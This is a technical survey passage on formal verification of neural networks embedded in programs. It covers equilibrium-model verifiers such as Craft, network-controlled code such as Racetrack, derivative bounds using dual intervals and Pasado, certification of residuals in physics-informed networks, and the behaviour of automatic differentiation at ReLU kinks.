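Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, turn the enclosure test into a verifier called Craft, for models that meet Winston and Kolter's condition. Craft works as follows:

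1. Compute the solution for the original image and start with a set containing only that point.
2. Simplify the set and enlarge it slightly.
3. Apply one solver step to the whole set, for all permitted images at once.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the new set lies inside the previous one. It then contains every solution.
5. Apply more solver steps to tighten the set, checking the property after each.

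Step 4 is the difficult part because deciding exactly whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete. Craft uses zonotopes with as many generators as state variables, plus a box. The generators form a basis, so the tool can express the new set's generators in terms of the old ones and check that the total along each old generator is at most 1, with an allowance for the boxes and centres. This test can miss a containment, but it never reports a false one. Its running time grows with the cube of the dimension.

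Müller and colleagues tested the first 100 images of each test set. "Survived" again counts correctly classified images that withstood a PGD attack.

| Data and model | State variables | Correct | ε | Survived | Proved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 99 | 0.05 | 70 | 36 | 17 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87 | 99 | 0.05 | 75 | 30 | 16 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 99 | 0.05 | 80 | 26 | 14 s |
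| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 97 | 0.05 | 80 | 68 | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 63 | 2/255 | 36 | 22 | 17 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 55 | 2/255 | 32 | 29 | 41 s |

The convolutional models are the largest but have the smallest gaps between "survived" and "proved", so state size is a poor guide to difficulty here. SemiSDP, an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, could not go beyond 87 variables. On the 87-variable model at ε = 0.05, it proved 24 images and took about 600 seconds per image. At ε = 0.1, neither tool proved any image on the two models used in the comparison.

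Müller and colleagues also repeated the 87-variable test with parts of Craft removed. With boxes alone, Craft enclosed the solutions for all 100 images but proved none robust. Without the enlargement in step 2, it found an enclosure for only 50 images and proved 9 robust. When the final set also had to pass the containment test, Craft proved none robust, so the tightening in step 5 is essential.

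These proofs cover the exact solution, but the program stops as soon as its state changes by less than a tolerance. The resulting error is easier to bound than that of an ODE solver. If the program stops at z with residual r = z − f(z, x), then z exactly solves the equation with r added to the right-hand side, so the bound on how far solutions move also limits the distance from z to the exact solution. In the example with 0.5 tanh(z), a residual of 0.001 puts z within 0.002 of the exact solution. The program can compute the residual for each input as it runs, up to rounding error.

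### Loops in ordinary code

General-purpose program analysers handle an unbounded loop by collecting every state it might pass through, because the loop might exit at any of them. If the loop converges to a unique solution, the collected states include many that are never the solution. Müller and colleagues demonstrate the resulting imprecision on a short program that computes square roots by repeated correction. For inputs between 16 and 20, the true roots lie between 4 and 4.472, and the standard analysis gives bounds of 3.738 and 4.520. For inputs between 16 and 25, its bounds are zero and infinity, while Craft still finds a tight interval.

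Craft avoids following the whole loop only because it relies on an existing proof that the loop converges to one solution. Without such a proof, the general problem is undecidable even for the small repeated networks that Bournez and colleagues constructed.

### Branches that depend on a network's output

A program can also use a network's output to decide what to do next. Suppose a vehicle starts at x in [−0.1, 0.1], and there is an obstacle at 0 that it must have left behind after one move. The program adds 1 to x if the network's output is positive and subtracts 1 otherwise. If the verifier bounds the output between −0.2 and 0.3, it has to consider both branches. It now has two choices:

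- Split the analysis and keep two sets, [−1.1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1.1]. Both are safe.
- Merge them into the interval [−1.1, 1.1]. This contains the obstacle, so the result is inconclusive.

Splitting is more precise, but 50 such decisions in a row can produce 2⁵⁰ sets, about a quadrillion. Tighter bounds on the network's output avoid the choice only if the true output has the same sign for every input in the set.

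*Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) analyses such a program together with its network. The test case is Racetrack, a C program of about 400 lines that steers a vehicle across a grid. At each of up to 50 steps, the program calls a network with 64 neurons per hidden layer to choose the vehicle's acceleration. Crab, a program analyser, works out which inputs can reach the network. A network verifier, either DeepSymbol or ERAN, then bounds the outputs for those inputs, and Crab uses these bounds to continue analysing the program. The two tools repeat this exchange on each pass through the loop.

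If the network can choose only move 1 or move 7, merging them into a single interval from 1 to 7 adds five moves that it never makes. This was too imprecise for Racetrack, so Christakis and colleagues used a representation that can store several separate intervals. They also had to handle lookup tables exactly, because the program stores its map in arrays.

The evaluation covered 26 variants with different maps, networks and amounts of random noise. With well-trained networks and the least noise, the joint analysis proved for most starting positions that the vehicle always reaches the goal without crashing. Crab alone, which had to allow for any network output, could not prove that the vehicle reaches the goal or that it avoids crashing. The joint analysis took between 12 and 19 minutes per starting position on average, and analyzing the network accounted for only 16% to 30% of that time.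 Each run covered a single starting position, so the uncertainty came from the noise rather than from a large input set.

### Training a program with branches to be safe

Certified training needs a gradient, and branches can hide part of it. Suppose a program takes the first branch with probability p, and the worst-case losses on the two branches are L₁ and L₂. The expected loss is

pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂

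Differentiating along the branches a run took accounts for changes in L₁ and L₂ but omits the term (L₁ − L₂) × dp/dθ, where θ is a trained weight. Training needs that term to learn to choose the safer branch more often.

*Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) recovers this information with a version of REINFORCE, a method for estimating gradients through random choices. The training procedure samples paths through the program, constructs a worst-case safety loss symbolically for each, and uses these losses to update the weights. The paper reports that this significantly outperforms DiffAI, an earlier method for training with sound bounds. As with GAINS, training covers only sampled paths, so the finished program still needs a verifier that covers every path.

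### Optimisation layers and simulators

An optimisation layer can sometimes be rewritten as an equilibrium model. Consider a layer that returns the w minimising

½wᵀQw − λᵀw, subject to w ≥ 0

where λ is the layer's input and Q is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues. The conditions for a minimum are equivalent to

w = ReLU((I − Q)w + λ)

This is Winston and Kolter's model with W = I − Q, and the margin m is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Craft's method therefore applies in principle. Layers with more general constraints need other activation functions and sound bounds for them.

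Published verifiers for general optimisation layers are harder to find, and none seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. FI-ODE's interval bounds cover only the one small optimisation problem in its vector field. The survey *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (2024) describes a form of verification in which software uses fixed rules to check that a problem is convex. Convexity makes the layer's problem well behaved, but the check does not bound how the answer changes with the input. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) instead uses differentiable optimisation to verify ordinary layered networks.

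The reachability tools used for neural ODEs can also analyse a differentiable simulator that solves smooth equations. CORA, for instance, could analyse a predator–prey model with fitted growth rates, and DiffReach has handled the equations of a quadrotor. Collisions are harder because the time of contact depends on the starting state and the motion changes abruptly at contact. The verifier then has to split or merge paths, as it does for a branch in ordinary code. Reachability methods for hybrid systems address this combination of smooth motion and abrupt changes, but it is unclear how well they scale to a full physics simulator with many contacts.

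### Connecting the network's proof to the program's property

Even when a verifier can handle the network, its proof may not establish the property the program needs. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the *embedding gap*. A program converts real-world quantities into numbers for the network and converts the network's output into an action. For example, a car must brake when an obstacle is closer than 30 metres, and its network is trained on distances divided by 100. The verifier proves that the network brakes for every input below 0.3. If the program divides by 10 instead, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover an obstacle 20 metres away, which enters the network as 2.

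Cordeiro and colleagues discuss two languages for writing specifications at a higher level than individual network inputs. CAISAR can state properties of several networks and send them to many different verifiers. Vehicle connects to fewer verifiers, but it can pass a proved network property to Agda, a proof assistant in which a developer can prove a property of the larger system. Vehicle's type system also checks array sizes before verification starts. Both languages rely on existing verifiers for the network itself, so verifying a program that contains an equilibrium model still requires a tool such as Craft.

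## Can verifiers bound the derivatives of a differentiable program?

Some properties concern how a program's output changes when its input changes. For example, a lender may require that a credit score never falls when an applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. Checking this directly requires comparing two runs of the model, but most verifiers analyse one run at a time. Using derivatives avoids the comparison, because the score has this property if its derivative with respect to income is at least zero at every input in the set.

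A bound on the gradient also gives a Lipschitz constant. If the gradient's length never exceeds L in a convex region, the outputs at any two inputs there differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Among reachability methods, mixed monotonicity requires bounds on the Jacobian, and SLR requires a bound on how strongly the flow stretches distances.

Bounds on the output do not provide these. The function 0.01 sin(1000x) never leaves the range ±0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

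### From dual numbers to dual intervals

*Automatic differentiation* applies the rules of calculus to each operation in a program. In forward mode, every variable holds a *dual number* a + bε, where a is its value and b is its derivative with respect to one chosen input. Setting ε² = 0 makes ordinary multiplication reproduce the product rule:

(a + bε)(c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε

The chain rule becomes f(a + bε) = f(a) + f′(a)bε. Reverse mode uses the same rules but works backwards from the output, which is faster for programs with many inputs and few outputs.

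To cover a whole set of inputs, a verifier can replace a and b with intervals. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, call the result a dual interval. Consider the equation dx/dt = x(1 − x), a common model of population growth, and one Euler step of length 0.5:

y = x + 0.5x(1 − x)

Suppose x starts in [0.2, 0.6], and we want to prove that a larger start always gives a larger result. The exact flow has this property because solutions on a line cannot cross, but an Euler solver with long steps can violate it. The dual intervals are:

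- x = [0.2, 0.6] + [1, 1]ε
- 1 − x = [0.4, 0.8] + [−1, −1]ε
- x(1 − x) = [0.08, 0.48] + [−0.2, 0.6]ε
- y = [0.24, 0.84] + [0.9, 1.3]ε

The derivative is at least 0.9, which proves the property for one step. It also means that y increases with x, so the extremes of y are at the ends of the input range. This narrows the bound on y from [0.24, 0.84] to [0.28, 0.72].

### Where the bounds lose precision

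Further steps are harder. If y′ is the derivative so far, the rules of calculus give the next derivative as

y′ + 0.5(y′(1 − y) − y y′)

Interval arithmetic treats the three copies of y′ as unrelated, and the two copies of y as well. Collecting the terms gives (1.5 − y)y′, in which each appears once. The table compares the two forms, using the plain interval bounds on y in both:

| Euler steps | True range of the derivative | Operation by operation | One formula per step |
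|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.90, 1.30] | [0.90, 1.30] | [0.90, 1.30] |
| 2 | [0.70, 1.59] | [0.43, 1.69] | [0.59, 1.64] |
| 3 | [0.48, 1.78] | [−0.69, 2.26] | [0.20, 2.03] |

After three steps, only the collected formula still proves that the result increases with the starting value. If the tool also uses each proof of monotonicity to tighten the range of y before the next step, the derivative bounds become exact.

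Differentiation generally makes this problem worse. According to Singh and colleagues, a differentiated program can have two to five times as many nonlinear operations as the original. One multiplication becomes two, and one division becomes four nonlinear operations. Zonotopes preserve some of the links between variables, but every nonlinear operation adds an independent error term.

Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, therefore bound whole groups of operations at once. Their tool, Pasado, has one procedure each for the chain, product and quotient rules. The chain rule multiplies f′(x) by the derivative y of the previous operations. Pasado bounds this product as follows:

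1. Evaluate f′(x)y on a grid of points in the box of possible x and y.
2. Fit a plane Ax + By + C to these points by linear regression.
3. Find the largest distance D between the plane and the true product anywhere in the box.
4. Move the plane up and down by D to get an upper and a lower bound.

The third step ensures that the result is sound. For a fixed x, the difference between the product and the plane is linear in y, so the distance is largest at one end of y's range. That leaves one problem in x for each end, and Pasado solves both by checking the corners and the points where f″(x)y = A.

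The sigmoid σ shows why grouping helps. Its slope is σ(1 − σ), which lies between 0.197 and 0.25 for inputs in [−1, 1]. Multiplying separate intervals for σ and 1 − σ gives the wider interval [0.072, 0.534].

Pasado can also differentiate through an ODE solver unrolled for a fixed number of steps. In one example, Laurel and colleagues set out to prove that a climate model with uncertain physical parameters always gives a warmer result after 12 Euler steps if it starts warmer. They report that earlier analyses were too imprecise to prove this. On differential equations from climate science, chemistry and finance, Pasado's bounds were on average 1.31 to 2.81 times as precise as those of an earlier zonotope analysis. Its Lipschitz bounds for the largest convolutional network they tested were up to 2,750 times as precise.

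The case studies include neural ODEs, but as with other unrolled solvers, the bounds cover the solver's output rather than the exact flow, and they loosen as the number of steps grows.

### Monotonicity of an income classifier

Singh and colleagues describe a test of Pasado on a network that predicts income level from census data. The network has 87 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 tanh neurons each. Five inputs are continuous: age, years of education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours. For each of 100 people, the analysis varied all five together around the person's actual values and kept the other 82 inputs fixed. Earlier work had varied only one feature at a time.

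The size of the variation is given in standard deviations. A variation of 0.4, for example, covers ages from 33.2 to 44.1 and working weeks from 35.5 to 45.4 hours. For each person and feature, the tool had to prove that the derivative was always positive or always negative, for a total of 500 possible proofs at each size.

Plain intervals proved far fewer cases once the variation reached 0.05. Zonotopes and Pasado performed about equally up to 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the zonotope count fell almost to zero while Pasado's stayed high, and beyond 0.6 all three methods failed on most features. On average, intervals took 0.079 seconds, zonotopes 12 seconds and Pasado 39 seconds.

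These counts measure the precision of the analysis, not the fairness of the model, because a proof that predicted income always falls with more education would also count as a success. The network is also tiny, and each proof covers only inputs close to one person's data.

### Networks that solve physics equations

Other properties involve second derivatives. For instance, a function of one variable is convex if its second derivative is never negative. Singh and colleagues describe a general construction from 2022, by some of the same researchers, that bounds derivatives of any order. The user supplies sound bounds for basic functions such as the exponential, and the construction combines them.

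Second derivatives are also common in partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in both time and space. A *physics-informed neural network*, or PINN, represents the solution of such an equation. In a neural ODE the network is the vector field, but in a PINN the network u(t, x) is the solution itself, so evaluating it requires no solver. Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, is one example:

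∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) ∂²u/∂x² = 0

For an imperfect network, the left side is not exactly zero. Its value is the *residual*, which training tries to make small at sampled points. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) bounds the residual over the whole domain. Its method, ∂-CROWN, first uses CROWN to bound the input of every neuron. It then goes through the layers again to compute linear bounds on the first and second derivatives, reusing the CROWN bounds so that this pass takes time proportional to the number of layers. Finally, it combines the bounds according to the equation.

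A single pass over the domain is too loose. ∂-CROWN therefore keeps splitting the piece where the proved bound is furthest from the sampled extremes, up to two million times. The table shows the largest squared residual for four tanh networks, which have between 160 and 500 hidden neurons:

| Equation | Largest in 10,000 samples | Largest in a million samples | Proved upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
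| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The last row gives the strongest reason to want a proof, because the network looks accurate with 10,000 samples but a million samples reveal a region where it fails badly. The times are for a laptop processor, and all four problems have only one space dimension. Training the Burgers network took about 13 minutes, and certifying it took roughly 350 times as long. Other methods gave looser bounds. With 10,000 seconds each on the Burgers residual, ∂-CROWN reached a bound of 13, the general library auto_LiRPA 178, and interval propagation 2,780.

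A small residual does not guarantee a small error in the solution. For the equation dx/dt = λx, a residual of at most r and a correct starting value give

error at time T ≤ r(e^(λT) − 1)/λ

For T = 2, the error is at most 0.86r when λ = −1 and can reach about 4,400r when λ = 5. By contrast, the Allen–Cahn network has a mean solution error of only 0.0079 despite its large residual. Eiras and colleagues state that their method gives no formal guarantee about the solution error, although it was correlated with the residual in their tests on Burgers' equation.

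Later work addresses this gap. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) uses dReal and auto_LiRPA to bound the residual and other error terms, then converts them into a bound on the solution error. The bounds are conservative, especially for stiff equations. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (2026) adds lower bounds on the error, which show how much an upper bound may overestimate it. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) bounds the residual's average size over the domain, which many error estimates require rather than its largest value. *TorchLean* (2026) formalises in Lean the last step of a residual proof, which combines interval bounds on u and its derivatives into a bound on the residual.

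### What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so software has to pick a value there, usually 0. This can give a wrong answer even for a smooth function. The program

relu(x) − relu(−x)

returns x for every input, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. At x = 0, however, automatic differentiation adds relu′(0) to relu′(0) and returns 0.

No other choice of relu′(0) solves the problem. If relu′(0) = c, the computed derivative of the program above is 2c, which is correct only for c = 0.5. The program relu(x) − relu(relu(x)) always returns 0, but its computed derivative at zero is c − c², which is correct only for c = 0 or c = 1.

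Branches can cause the same problem. Abadi and Plotkin give the example "if x = 0 then 0 else x", which also returns x for every input. At zero, the program takes the first branch, a constant, so the computed derivative is 0 instead of 1. Their language avoids this by leaving comparisons undefined at the boundary between branches.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) show in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* that the rarity of kinks, a common reason for dismissing these errors, is not sufficient. Suppose a program computes the constant y = 1/2 and then returns relu(y − 1/2) + 1/2. The second step has only one kink, but every input to the program reaches it. The paper also constructs continuous functions that are each differentiable almost everywhere but whose composition is not.

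They then consider functions that consist of analytic pieces with analytic boundaries, which include nearly everything in deep learning. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. They prove that automatic differentiation returns the true derivative of these piecewise functions except on a set of inputs with zero total volume. In *ωPAP Spaces*, Huot, Lew and colleagues (2023) extend the theory to recursive programs. They also prove that gradient descent with derivatives from automatic differentiation converges on differentiable functions if both the starting point and the learning rate are random. If either is fixed, they can construct PyTorch programs on which gradient descent diverges.

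Covering almost all inputs is enough for many uses in training, but a verifier has to cover every input. The exceptions can occur in practice. For example, when a patch of an image is black, the input to every ReLU in a layer without biases is exactly zero.

### Sound bounds for code with kinks

DeepJ, which uses dual intervals, replaces the ordinary derivative with the *Clarke derivative*. At a kink, this is the set of all slopes between the limits of the nearby slopes, so for ReLU at zero it is [0, 1]. For relu(x) − relu(−x) on an interval around zero, DeepJ's rules give [0, 2], which is loose but contains the true derivative of 1.

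Laurel and colleagues demonstrate the method on an image contrast change. A pixel of brightness 0.95 becomes (0.95 − 0.5α)/(1 − α), capped at 1, with α between 0 and 0.1. Before the cap, the dual interval is [0.9, 1.05] + [0.4, 0.62]ε. The cap may or may not apply, and a capped pixel has derivative 0, so the derivative bound widens to [0, 0.62].

On a convolutional network with more than 62,000 neurons, DeepJ analysed 100 CIFAR-10 images in a median time of 15 seconds for contrast, 15 seconds for haze and under 1.4 minutes for rotation. These problems have only one varying input, the strength of the perturbation, so one forward pass is enough. DeepJ can also account for floating-point rounding, which makes it 2.8 to 4.1 times slower.

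Before a verifier combines the slopes of two branches, it must prove that the branches agree at their boundary. The program "if x < 0 then 0 else 1" has slope 0 on both branches, but its output jumps at zero. A verifier that only combined the two slopes would wrongly report that the output never changes. DeepJ therefore accepts branches only under certain conditions, and it does not support unbounded loops or recursion.

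A verifier also has to distinguish a function's true derivative from the value that automatic differentiation returns. For "if x = 0 then 0 else x", the derivative bound [1, 1] is correct, but it excludes the 0 that automatic differentiation returns at x = 0. If a controller uses the computed gradient, the proof must also cover that 0.

A check on second derivatives can miss a much larger error. For example, the equation u″ = 0 on [−1, 1] with u = 1 at both ends has only one solution, u = 1. The network relu(x) + relu(−x) computes |x|, which also equals 1 at both ends. Automatic differentiation returns a second derivative of 0 at every point, so the computed residual is zero, yet the network is wrong by 1 at x = 0. To rule this out, a verifier would also have to bound the jump in slope at the kink, from −1 to 1. The four networks that Eiras and colleagues certified avoid the problem because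 they use tanh, which is smooth.
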